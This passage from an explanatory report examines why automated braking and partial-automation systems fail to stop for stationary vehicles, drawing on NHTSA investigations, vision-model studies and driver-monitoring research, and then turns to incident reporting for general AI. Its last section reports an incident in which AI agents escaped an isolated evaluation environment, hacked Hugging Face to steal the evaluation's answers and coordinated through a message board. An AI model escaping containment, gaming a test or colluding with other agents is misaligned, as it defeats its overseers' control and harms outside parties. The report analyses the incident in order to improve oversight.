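√(108.5² − 2 × 32.2 × 124) ≈ 62 feet per second, or about 42 mph

The NTSB gives about 39 mph. The difference probably comes from how one treats the first 0.2 seconds. The calculation above assumes no braking at all during that time, whereas if the force builds up evenly, the impact speed is about 38 mph. (On that assumption, the car at 62 mph would need only 138 feet, so the NTSB's two figures don't come from quite the same model.)

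The NTSB cites a study of US crash data that put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

The larger assumption behind the 146-foot stopping distance is that the car will detect the hazard in time. When the Philadelphia car was 146 feet from the Elantra, about 1.4 seconds away at its speed, its fused camera and radar data listed no vehicle for the software to brake for.

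### When is braking worth it?

Why not have the car brake on weaker evidence? The answer depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that there really is a vehicle in the car's path, *M* the cost of a miss (failing to brake for a real vehicle) and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Braking is the better choice when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

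If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability that braking is needed exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%. A 90% threshold would make sense only if a false alarm were nine times as bad as a miss. That sounds absurd, because a needless stop usually just frightens people, while a miss at 70 mph can kill them.

But a miss is harmless if the driver brakes. Suppose drivers avoid the collision nine times out of ten. A miss by the software is then on average only 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the threshold rises almost tenfold, to 4.8%. It can rise to 90% if drivers are very reliable.

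The other half of the problem is that real hazards are rare. In this invented example, a car passes a million stationary objects that could be mistaken for a vehicle in its lane, such as bridges, signs and parked cars, and ten of them are stopped vehicles in its lane. Its detector catches 99% of the real ones and wrongly reacts to one harmless object in 1,000. It therefore produces about ten correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so when the car brakes, there is only about a 1% chance that a stopped vehicle is in its lane.

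Engineers can raise the threshold, so that the system gives fewer false alarms but misses more real vehicles, or they can fit a better detector. The next table compares these options, with the harm from one false alarm set to 1.

| Invented system | Real vehicles missed, of 10 | False alarms | Total cost if the driver never reacts (a miss costs 200) | Total cost if the driver reacts 9 times in 10 (a miss costs 20) |
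|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic braking | 10 | 0 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Low threshold | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 1,002 |
| High threshold | 6 | 50 | 1,250 | 170 |
| Better detector | 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 12 |

The best threshold for automatic braking depends on how reliably the driver reacts. If the driver usually reacts, the high threshold is clearly best among the systems that use the ordinary detector, and the low one is worse than having no automatic braking. The low threshold is best when the driver never reacts, even though 99% of the braking it triggers is unnecessary.

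A high threshold for triggering emergency braking makes sense when the system is a backup to someone who is driving. If partial automation then steers the car and holds its speed for an hour at a time, the driver may stop watching, and the same threshold becomes too high. In principle, engineers could lower it whenever lane centering is on, or when the driver-monitoring camera detects that the driver is looking away.

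Real software also has more options than braking or not braking. It can wait for a clearer view, though at 75 mph the car travels 11 feet every tenth of a second. It can sound a warning, brake gently at first, or simply stop accelerating. These responses do less harm when the alarm is false, so by the same formula they should have lower thresholds.

### Cars that brake for nothing

NHTSA has several open or recent investigations into reported false alarms, in which owners of cars and trucks say the brakes came on with nothing ahead.

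NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) covers 156,376 Volkswagen Atlas SUVs from the 2018 and 2019 model years and describes 264 reports of inadvertent braking. Eight of the reports involved an alleged injury and two an alleged crash. The 2019 models had the highest rate of such reports among comparable Volkswagens, while the 2018 models did not stand out. In December 2024, NHTSA therefore moved only the 2019 models to an engineering analysis, EA24004.

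A month later NHTSA opened an investigation, EA25002, into 295,125 Honda Insights and Passports. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) counts 475 reports, three of them alleging a crash. Its text mentions two reports of injury, but its table lists three injury incidents with eight people hurt. In an older and more serious case, on Honda's CR-V and Accord, NHTSA found 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may have been related to needless braking.

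Volkswagen and Honda both suggested that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. Many of the owners said that dealers could not reproduce the fault or told them the braking was normal. Both accounts could be correct. If engineers set a threshold knowing that it will produce some false alarms, a false alarm is part of normal operation, and a dealer who looks for a broken part won't find one.

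False alarms can be dangerous in heavy trucks. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks made by Daimler. Of the 347 reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. Daimler replied that the vast majority of these braking events are very brief and slow the truck by five miles an hour.

In the Volkswagen case and the newer Honda case, fewer than 1% of the reports involved a crash. The share among all false alarms is probably even lower, because drivers are more likely to report the frightening ones. So a miss at highway speed may well be hundreds of times as harmful as a typical false alarm. But these counts don't include the harm done when an annoyed driver switches AEB off and it can't brake in a later emergency.

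NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla in February 2022 after complaints about sudden braking under Autopilot and cruise control had risen from 99 to 314. Basenor's *NHTSA Closes 2022 Tesla Phantom Braking Probe* (2026) reports that the agency closed the investigation on 2 July 2026 without identifying any crash or injury. Basenor sells Tesla accessories and relies on a post on X, so its account is weaker evidence than NHTSA's own documents. It reports that complaints about the roughly 695,000 cars investigated fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, after Tesla updated the software. It also reports that NHTSA believed Tesla's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone "likely contributed" to the problem.

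If so, radar causes some false alarms but also prevents others, because a shadow that the camera system misclassifies as an obstacle returns no radar echo.

### Would better sensors solve it?

Carmakers argued that FMVSS 127 would make false alarms more common, according to Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking, automakers say* (2024). They are right if the sensor and software stay the same, because catching more stopped vehicles at 62 mph then means acting on weaker evidence. But both can change. In the invented example, the better detector outperformed both thresholds by a wide margin, whoever was driving. Automotive News notes that better sensors are expensive and will get cheaper only when carmakers buy them in large numbers, which a mandate could bring about. Greg Brannon, an engineer at the motoring organisation AAA, told the outlet that consumers would have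 to accept an imperfect technology and that carmakers would have to get comfortable with "pushing that envelope a little bit more".

NHTSA's comparison of four AEB systems on Daimler trucks gives some support to the reply. Three were versions of Daimler's own Detroit Assurance, and they had similar rates of false-alarm claims. The fourth, Wabco's OnGuard, had a significantly lower rate on the same models and model years. Evidently, a truck can have AEB without producing false alarms at the Detroit Assurance rate.

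But OnGuard may have fewer false alarms because it has a higher threshold for braking at all, and NHTSA's comparison doesn't include how often each system failed to brake for a real hazard. Complaints about Tesla may likewise have fallen because the updates made the software better at telling hazards from shadows, or only because they made it slower to react to either. Showing that a detector has improved requires measuring both false alarms and missed hazards.

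Track tests are good at measuring how often a car fails to brake for a stopped target, but not how often it brakes for no reason. A few dozen runs will expose a car that misses the target a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that false alarms happen less than once in 100,000 objects, engineers would need about 300,000 passes without one. No test track can provide that many, so the evidence has to come from ordinary roads. A carmaker could, for example, run new software in customers' cars without letting it control the brakes, and record when it would have braked.

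### Two weeks' worth of traffic jams

For its *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), AAA drove five 2024 models with partial automation in traffic on Los Angeles highways over five weekdays in October 2024. The Ford F-150 and Lexus RX had hands-off systems, and the Honda Accord, Mazda CX-30 and Volkswagen Atlas had hands-on ones. Together the cars covered about 1,700 miles in 81 hours, at an average of 21 mph. The drivers left the automation on wherever it would operate and pressed a button when it did something abnormal or inadequate. Cameras and pedal sensors let the researchers check each event afterwards.

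Notable events occurred every 3.2 miles on average, or about every nine minutes, and the driver had to intervene in 85% of them. The most common was a poor response to another vehicle cutting in, which happened every 8.6 miles, followed by poor lane centering, every 11.3 miles.

The study provides little evidence about how the systems handle approaching a stopped vehicle at highway speed, because the cars had almost no chance to do so in a traffic jam. It is useful because it counts failures that didn't end in a crash, over a known number of miles. A week of driving produced roughly 530 events, enough for AAA to compare systems.

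Hands-on systems had an event every 2.3 miles and hands-off systems every 7.2. AAA rotated its drivers between the cars so that one strict driver wouldn't skew a single car's score. With three cars in one group and two in the other, the gap may reflect the particular models more than hands-off driving itself. The hands-off cars also prompted the driver to take the wheel every 5.5 miles, so drivers handled some of the situations where the system might have had an event.

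The drivers had to step in about once every four miles, which must have kept them aware that the car needed supervision. A system that fails less often gives its driver fewer reminders, so the driver may be less ready when it does fail. Better software can therefore make each remaining miss more dangerous.

In AAA's trial runs, too many other drivers cut in when the test cars left longer gaps, so for the study it set four of the five cars to their shortest following distance. The Lexus allowed only its second-shortest. An owner who chooses the shortest gap will also have fewer cut-ins, but less time to stop when the vehicle ahead swerves round a broken-down car.

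## Experiments on vision models and on the drivers who supervise them

In a real crash, the light, the road, the software and the driver all contribute, and investigators have to work backwards from the result. An experimenter can change one thing, such as whether a police car's lights are flashing, and keep everything else the same. But an experiment can easily leave out something that matters on a highway at night. Most experiments on this problem use research software, short distances or volunteers who know that someone is watching.

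### Flashing lights and falling confidence

NHTSA studied 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit vehicles at emergency and roadwork scenes. *PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a vehicle's emergency lights make it harder for software to recognise. The researchers were from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, Fujitsu and the University of California, Irvine.

Researchers filmed a white Honda Civic for 30 seconds through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. The Honda's red and blue emergency lights were off for the first 15 seconds and flashing for the rest. They then ran four widely used object detectors (YOLOv9, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) on every frame. Each detector is a neural network that marks the objects in an image and gives each one a confidence score between 0 and 1.

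The detectors' confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, at times falling below 0.4 in three of the four detectors. SSD's confidence was 0.98 in one frame with the lights off and 0.03 in another with them on.

In a test with a blue light, a light sensor measured about 1.3 flashes a second, and the confidence of all four detectors rose and fell at the same frequency, which is good evidence that the flashes caused the swings. A car at 70 mph travels about 79 feet in one cycle, so a detector that loses the vehicle for half of each cycle misses it for about 40 feet at a time. The team tried three tracking programs, which link detections from one frame to the next, but none bridged these gaps.

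The team found the same effect with six other driver-assistance cameras and a phone, though its size varied with the camera and the flashing lights. Faster R-CNN still found the car in 90% of frames at a confidence threshold of 0.9 with one blue set of lights, but its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames with a red and blue set. Darkness mattered most, and in bright daylight the lights made little difference and Faster R-CNN's confidence never fell below 0.95.

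Feldman and colleagues also built a remedy called Caracetamol. A filter removes the glare from each frame, and a copy of the detector, retrained on night images with artificial flashes added, examines the filtered frame. The original detector still examines the unfiltered frame, and a last step merges the two sets of results. The next table shows how the filter and the retrained copy performed on YouTube videos of emergency vehicles.

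| Detector | Average confidence, before and after | Detections above 0.5 | Detections above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 → 0.71 | 51% → 100% | 24% → 7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 → 0.81 | 71% → 95% | 28% → 61% |
| SSD | 0.49 → 0.56 | 47% → 56% | 23% → 21% |

Whether this is an improvement depends on the confidence level at which the car brakes. At 0.5, the fix helps YOLOv3 a great deal, but at 0.8 the retrained copy alone is worse than the original, and the car would depend on the merging step to keep the earlier detections. The team measured confidence in vehicles that were present but did not report how often the new software detected vehicles that weren't, so the fix might also cause more false alarms. The filter's training data included about 1,000 images from the same YouTube collection, which may have made the test somewhat easier.

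### Why the experiment does not explain a particular crash

The team used Tesla's camera but had no access to Tesla's detector, and it says its findings may not match what happened in the crashes. The four detectors were trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, whereas a carmaker's network has presumably been trained on far more images of roads at night. The experiment also left out radar, the braking threshold and the driver.

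Another limitation is that the team tested only up to 30 metres, where confidence was lower than at 10 metres. Automatic braking needs about 56 metres to stop a car from 70 mph, so the software has to recognise the vehicle at almost twice the longest distance tested.

Some of the best-documented crashes don't fit the explanation. The Culver City crash happened in the morning, when flashing lights should have made little difference, and neither of the fatal Ford crashes involved an emergency vehicle. The flashes could still have contributed to crashes at night. When the team reported its results, NHTSA replied that it knew of some systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing lights. Tesla replied that its programme for reporting security flaws did not cover adversarial changes to the environment. Tesla could properly test whether the flashes contributed by running its software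 on its recordings of the night-time crashes, with and without a glare filter.

### Too few examples

A network learns by adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its average error over the training examples. Suppose a fraction *f* of the examples show rare scenes. The average error is then

*L* = (1 − *f*) × *L*(common) + *f* × *L*(rare)

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of driving time, or about one second an hour. If *f* is 0.0003 and the two errors start equal, eliminating every rare error improves the average only about as much as reducing the common error by 0.03%. Training therefore puts very little pressure on the network to get rare scenes right unless engineers give them extra weight or collect more of them.

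Collecting more training examples is difficult. Construction vehicles are rare in nuScenes, a standard set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore. *Concept-based Explainable Data Mining with VLM for 3D Detection* (2025) used a model that processes images and text to pick out useful extra examples. Detectors trained on these selections had an average precision of only about 9% for construction vehicles. A detector would score 100% if it found every object and reported nothing else.

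Picking bicycles and construction vehicles gave 8.5%, compared with 9.3% for bicycles and motorcycles. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but the paper plausibly attributes it to the model doing the picking, which often confused construction vehicles with trucks and so would have had trouble finding more pictures of them.

Engineers sometimes make the problem worse by deliberately filtering out static objects. *Semantic-Drive* (2025), which describes a system for finding unusual scenes in recordings, notes that conventional perception software often treats these objects as background to reduce false alarms, and gives the example of a dumpster blocking the road. Filtering camera detections this way is similar to discarding stationary radar echoes. More training data would not help if a hand-written rule later removed the detection.

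### Detecting an obstacle and driving on

Researchers can separate recognition failures from planning failures by giving a driving model perfect information about its surroundings. If it still crashes, faulty recognition can't be the reason. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) did this as part of a larger test of seven learned driving models in the simulator CARLA.

One simulator study used 100 pairs of short routes. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something absent from the models' training data. On the altered routes, the models' success rate fell by 22.8% on average. One test blocks the whole road with trucks, vans or hay bales, so the car must stop and wait. In one run, TransFuser++, which uses a camera and a laser scanner, detected a vehicle in its path but still planned to continue at full speed. PlanT 2.0 gets the true position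 of every object from the simulator, and its score on this test fell by 69.5%.

In another test, PlanT scored 100 on a normal roadworks scene and 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign, even though it had the sign's exact position. It had apparently learned to steer round cones rather than round any obstacle.

When cars stood at unusual angles, like the fire truck parked diagonally in Culver City, two of the models in the same study often reported them at the angle that was normal in training. TransFuser++ sometimes got past the cars anyway. The scores of the four best models fell by only 7.2% on average when the researchers altered the look of a lead vehicle or a stop sign, or replaced a pedestrian with an animal. A hand-written planner with perfect information completed 95% of the altered routes, but the researchers had extended its rules to handle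 them, so this mainly shows that the routes were passable.

Seyam and colleagues found much the same weakness in more realistic scenes, which a simulator rebuilt from real recordings. A model called DiffusionDrive had detected the vehicle it hit in 95.9% of its collisions. But it hit stationary vehicles in only about 7% of runs, compared with 57% for oncoming vehicles and 50% for vehicles from the side.

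These results seem to conflict with the Philadelphia crash, in which the Ford's camera system never registered a threat. Differences in range and light may explain this. Seyam and colleagues counted a vehicle as detected if the model found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. A car at city speed can stop within 35 metres, but the Ford was travelling at 71 mph and could not. A model that recognises nearly every vehicle at 35 metres may still miss too many at 60 metres.

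Seyam and colleagues then searched for situations in which each model would crash and retrained its planner on 50 of them. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 37.5% to 19.2%, and the rate for a second model, SparseDrive, fell from 28.0% to 12.2%. These drops are good evidence that a shortage of examples was part of the problem. But when DiffusionDrive trained on the scenes made for SparseDrive, its collision rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points, compared with 18.3 when it trained on its own. A shared library of dangerous scenes may therefore help each company less than a search for its own software's weaknesses.

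Another method is to edit the hazard out of a real photograph and see whether the model's planned path changes. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with pedestrians and six driving models in *Beyond the Leaderboard*. In 787 cases, a model shown the edited photograph planned a path within a metre of where the pedestrian had been. Restoring the pedestrian produced a real avoiding move in only 15 of those cases, or 1.9%. Making the photograph look like night, which should not have changed the plan, moved the path more on average than restoring the pedestrian did.

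The models planned only 2.5 seconds ahead from recorded frames, and their plans did not affect the frames that followed, so they might have reacted later in a real drive. Some were also tested on footage from cameras they had not been trained on. The method would still suit stopped vehicles very well, because a carmaker could remove the fire truck from a recording and check whether the car's plan had depended on it at all.

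### Copying the car ahead

Engineers usually begin training an end-to-end model with imitation learning, in which the model learns to predict what a human driver did. The recordings contain the driver's actions but not the reasons for them, so the model can learn to rely on something that only correlates with the right action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this problem.

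*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) recounts the classic example of a dashboard indicator that lights up whenever the driver brakes. If the camera image includes the dashboard, a model can learn to brake when the light is on. Suppose the driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten frames a second. The light then predicts the braking correctly in 29 of the 30 frames, so the model looks excellent in training. On the road it never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

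Hiding the dashboard doesn't fully solve this, because a model that receives a few seconds of history can learn to repeat its own last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Such a model would tend to keep cruising because it was already cruising.

A model could similarly learn to brake only when the car ahead slows. Suppose that human drivers brake 100,000 times in a training set, and that the car ahead slowed first in all but 20 cases. A model that only copied the car ahead would reproduce 99.98% of the braking without learning that cars must not hit things. In a cut-out, the lead car swerves away without slowing much, so this model would have no cue to brake.

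None of these experiments directly tests whether driving models have learned this shortcut. The nearest evidence is a test by Gerstenecker and colleagues in which pedestrians walk along the lane. SimLingo, a model that also describes its driving in words, hit the pedestrians in 87% of runs. Its descriptions often mentioned following a car or cyclist that did not exist. It had evidently learned to follow traffic but not people on foot.

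A model can also copy a driver badly because the driver has information the model lacks. In simulation, the driver is often a program with access to the position of every object, including those hidden behind others. *LEAD* (2025) notes that copying such a program from camera images can be unreliable or unsafe. If the program brakes for a stopped car that is not yet visible to the camera, the model gets an example of braking with no visible reason.

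Imitation can't explain the early crashes. The Tesla in Culver City sped up after its lead vehicle left because engineers had programmed the cruise control to return to its set speed. A model that copied the car ahead might also speed up, and an investigator with only a speed trace could not tell which was the cause. In newer systems, engineers can discourage this shortcut by rewarding a model for avoiding collisions, but only if the simulations include enough stopped vehicles. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open problem.

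It also cites evidence that a driving model's skill at answering questions about causes is uncorrelated with how accurately it predicts a path. Investigators should therefore be wary of a model's explanation for why it didn't brake, which may sound sensible but have little to do with what controlled the car.

### Why reliability makes supervision harder

In the laboratory, even an unimpaired driver's attention can fail, because people are poor at watching a machine that almost always works. Better automation leaves drivers less attentive and less able to take over, which Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, call the irony of automation.

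One reason is that drivers learn from experience. Suppose a driver begins with no idea how often the car fails and has then seen it handle *n* stopped vehicles without a mistake. A standard estimate of the chance that it fails next time is

1 / (*n* + 2)

After eight successes the estimated chance of failure is 10%, and after 998 it is 0.1%. Drivers don't calculate this, but their trust grows in much the same way. Even if they judge the failure rate correctly, looking away is dangerous because a single failure can be fatal.

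A crash requires both the car and the driver to fail, so its probability is the product of their failure rates. These invented figures show what can happen as the car improves.

| The car fails to respond | The driver then fails to respond | Crashes per stopped vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 time in 10 | 1 time in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 time in 100 | 1 time in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 time in 1,000 | 1 time in 3 | 1 in 3,000 |
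| 1 time in 100,000 | Every time | 1 in 100,000 |

In this example, crashes at first become more common when the car is made ten times better. They become rare only when the car hardly needs the driver. Nobody has measured where real systems fall on such a curve.

Interviews with Tesla owners give some support to the idea. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* found complacency with Autopilot but not with the test version of Full Self-Driving. Respondents described working on a laptop while Autopilot was on, or driving 44 miles without looking up. They may have watched the test version more closely because they trusted it less. Interviews can't establish this because people may misremember or exaggerate.

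Simulator studies measure attention more directly. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using partial automation reacted to hazards significantly later, and with less time left before a collision, than when they drove themselves. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* summarises eye-tracking research which found that, in hands-off driving, drivers' gaze wanders more widely, rests less on the centre of the road and moves less often to the places where danger is likely. However, people may be less careful in a simulator than on a real road because no one can get hurt.

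### Eyes on the obstacle

Victor and colleagues, who worked at Volvo Cars, tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. Each driver supervised highly reliable automation for about 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. This was a cut-out, as in Culver City, but these drivers had been reminded to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

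The reminders kept the drivers looking ahead and holding the wheel, and some drivers had also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Yet 21 of 76 drivers, or 28%, crashed while looking at the object. Given the size of the group, the true share could plausibly be from 19% to 39%.

These drivers had seen the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it. At 70 mph, a driver who waits one second to see whether the car will brake needs about 103 more feet to stop.

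The 28% figure covers both objects, and some drivers may have decided that a garbage bag was safe to hit. Drivers on a test track may also trust the researchers to keep them safe. But the result is still a serious problem for driver monitoring. A camera could have confirmed that these drivers were looking at the road, and a steering-wheel sensor that they were holding the wheel, but neither can detect that a driver expects the car to brake.

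### What drivers do over a month

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent 29 people in the Boston area a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks each and filmed them to see how they behaved once the novelty wore off. The researchers recorded how often the drivers did something that needed their eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

Volvo changed the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The last group had more insistent warnings to hold the wheel, with escalating colours and sounds. The table shows the share of time each group spent on distracting tasks.

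| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Partial automation, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Partial automation, weeks 3–4 | Hours of automation in weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 drivers, original software | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B: 10 drivers, better lane centering | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C: 9 drivers, escalating warnings as well | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

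Drivers in the first two groups at first paid more attention with the automation on than without it, then relaxed, as one would expect if their trust was growing. The last column should be read with caution, because Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving shared among ten people, and a single long distraction could have changed it a great deal.

Similar doubts apply to a figure from an earlier study of the first group. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers who had got used to the Volvo system were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. The later analysis puts the odds at about 17 times, with a plausible range from 3 to 88, so it is fairly clear that the odds rose but uncertain by how much.

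Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) reported more reassuring results in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*. They followed 30 commuters for six to eight weeks in cars from Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo and Nissan. The drivers showed no significant rise in fatigue or fidgeting with the automation on, and they chose to drive manually in demanding conditions. The researchers also concluded that the drivers' use of the radio and text messages did not match common concerns about distraction.

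This study had a better comparison in one respect, because once a week the researchers told the drivers not to use the automation. In the Volvo study, drivers chose when to switch it on, and they may have done so on easy stretches where they would have done other things anyway. But a driver who is wide awake can still be looking at a phone, and a study of 30 people could miss a moderate effect. Together, the two studies suggest that partial automation doesn't make everyone inattentive, but that some drivers, in some cars, become much more distracted.

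### Wheel sensors and cameras

A monitoring system can err by warning an attentive driver or by failing to warn an inattentive one. A month-long study of Tesla drivers shows that steering-wheel sensors often make both errors.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a 2020 Model 3, which at the time checked attention only by measuring force on the wheel. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that the drivers covered just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings, or roughly one every three miles. For about half the warnings, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Drivers who get that many unnecessary warnings will probably come to treat them as a nuisance.

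A camera can measure where the driver is looking, which matters more. The fatal Ford crashes showed two weaknesses of camera monitoring. In one car, brief glances reset the driver's timer, and in the other, a phone held in the line of sight could have fooled the monitor. The first weakness comes from the rule that engineers apply to the camera's data, and different rules can give very different results.

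Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at a screen for 2.5 seconds and then at the road for half a second. Neither Ford's five-second timer nor Euro NCAP's three-second limit on a single look away would ever trigger a warning. But Euro NCAP also limits the total time spent looking away, and half a second on the road is too short to reset that total. It reaches the ten-second limit at the end of the fourth look at the screen, 11.5 seconds after the first one began.

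| Driver's behaviour | Wheel sensor | Camera with a single-glance limit | Camera that adds up glances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road, light grip | May warn needlessly | No warning | No warning |
| Hand on the wheel, long look at a phone in the lap | No warning | Warns | Warns |
| Repeated short looks at a screen | No warning if the driver nudges the wheel | No warning | Warns |
| Eyes on a stopped car, waiting for the system to brake | No warning | No warning | No warning |

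In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial-automation systems. Only Teammate in the Lexus LS did adequately, according to Fortune (2024). IIHS rated two others marginal and 11 poor, including systems from Tesla, Ford and Volvo. IIHS (2024) said that many cars didn't check properly whether the driver was watching the road, and that many reminders came too late or were too weak. The ratings are based on the design of the safeguards and don't measure how many crashes a better rating prevents.

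### Do stricter alerts change behaviour?

Alerts change how drivers behave. From the first week to the fourth, the Tesla drivers' rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which they let a reminder escalate fell by 64%. They had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to silence a reminder before it escalated. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each alert.

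A company that counted only escalated warnings would have seen a large improvement here, even though the drivers were less attentive. Cooper and colleagues also found that warnings became more frequent with use, while drivers' fatigue did not rise significantly. The number of warnings is therefore a poor measure of attention without a record of where drivers are looking.

Autopilot locks out drivers who ignore its warnings, but a few keep ignoring them. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts among the Tesla drivers. That driver alone could easily have distorted the results of such a small study.

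In the Volvo study, the group with escalating warnings was the most distracted of the three, but this doesn't show that stricter alerts failed. That group also drove more on highways and used the automation more, and the researchers told it about the system's benefits while telling the other two groups about its limits. Those differences could easily have caused the extra distraction. The warnings also prompted drivers only to keep their hands on the wheel, which they can do while eating.

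The best evidence for alerts comes from Victor and colleagues, whose reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road. That should prevent crashes like the one in San Antonio, where the driver was looking at a screen. It would do less for the drivers on the test track who watched the obstacle until they hit it. A carmaker could largely settle whether alerts help by using a software update to assign owners different alert rules at random. It could then compare how long they looked away, as recorded by the cabin camera, and how soon they braked for stopped traffic.

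## Oversight and reporting lessons for other AI systems

Much of the evidence on these crashes exists because US law makes someone responsible for collecting it. The NTSB investigates, companies report crashes to NHTSA, cars record the last few seconds before a crash, and manufacturers must publicly describe the defect when they issue a recall. General AI systems, such as chatbots and agents that carry out tasks on computers, have weaker versions of these arrangements or none. In June 2025, experts convened by California's governor recommended mandatory incident reporting modelled on that in healthcare and transport, according to Mondaq's *California Releases Comprehensive Report for AI Governance*.

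A hacking incident a year later was an early test of such rules. OpenAI was evaluating how well its AI agents could break into computers, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to the evaluation. About 1,200 agents found a message board that they used to coordinate, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July 2026.

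### An investigator separate from the regulator

The NTSB is not part of NHTSA, so it can criticise NHTSA's work. In its April 2026 letters, the NTSB listed "insufficient federal oversight" of partial automation among the safety issues it had found in the two fatal Ford crashes, a criticism NHTSA would have found hard to write about itself. The NTSB can also subpoena evidence, and it chooses what to examine.

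The NTSB's weakness is that nobody has to follow its recommendations. In 2017 it asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that investigators need from automated cars. It also asked NHTSA to require carmakers to record that data and report the miles driven. The NTSB closed all three recommendations in 2026 as "unacceptable action" and replaced them with new ones. It is also slow. It took two years to report on the Ford crashes, and an AI company may replace a model several times in that period.

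No public body investigates AI incidents as the NTSB investigates crashes. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI incident, but only because OpenAI gave them access. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events from 26 June to 13 July, a period of 18 days, although the company had already detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Under similar terms, the NTSB could have published the Ford's sensor readings but not criticised its driver monitoring.

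In 2016, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a standing investigator, the National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the NTSB. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) makes a more detailed proposal. It recommends giving California's Office of Emergency Services new powers to compel records and testimony, order a developer to answer specific questions, examine the systems with outside experts and publish its findings.

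That would give California an investigator, but under the proposal the same office would also receive the incident reports and decide which new kinds of incident companies must report. If it had set a threshold badly, it would be investigating its own mistake.

Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) suggests that private auditors could also gather the facts after an incident. In September 2026, California passed a law to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks, according to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Outside auditors would have the technical skill to investigate, but an auditor that had already reviewed a model favourably should not investigate its failure.

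### What AI companies have to report

NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses triggers that are easy to check, such as a death or an airbag deployment, so a carmaker doesn't have to decide whether its software was at fault before reporting. The reports have helped NHTSA open investigations, but crashes that nobody tells the company about go unreported.

California's AI law, SB 53, requires much more judgment. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

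- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

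In August 2026, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody was physically hurt, so only the deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena explain that all of that category's conditions must hold at once and that each is open to argument in this case. A developer might need a full investigation to find out whether it has to report, even though the report is meant to tell the state that something needs investigating.

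These are the main duties as they stand in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
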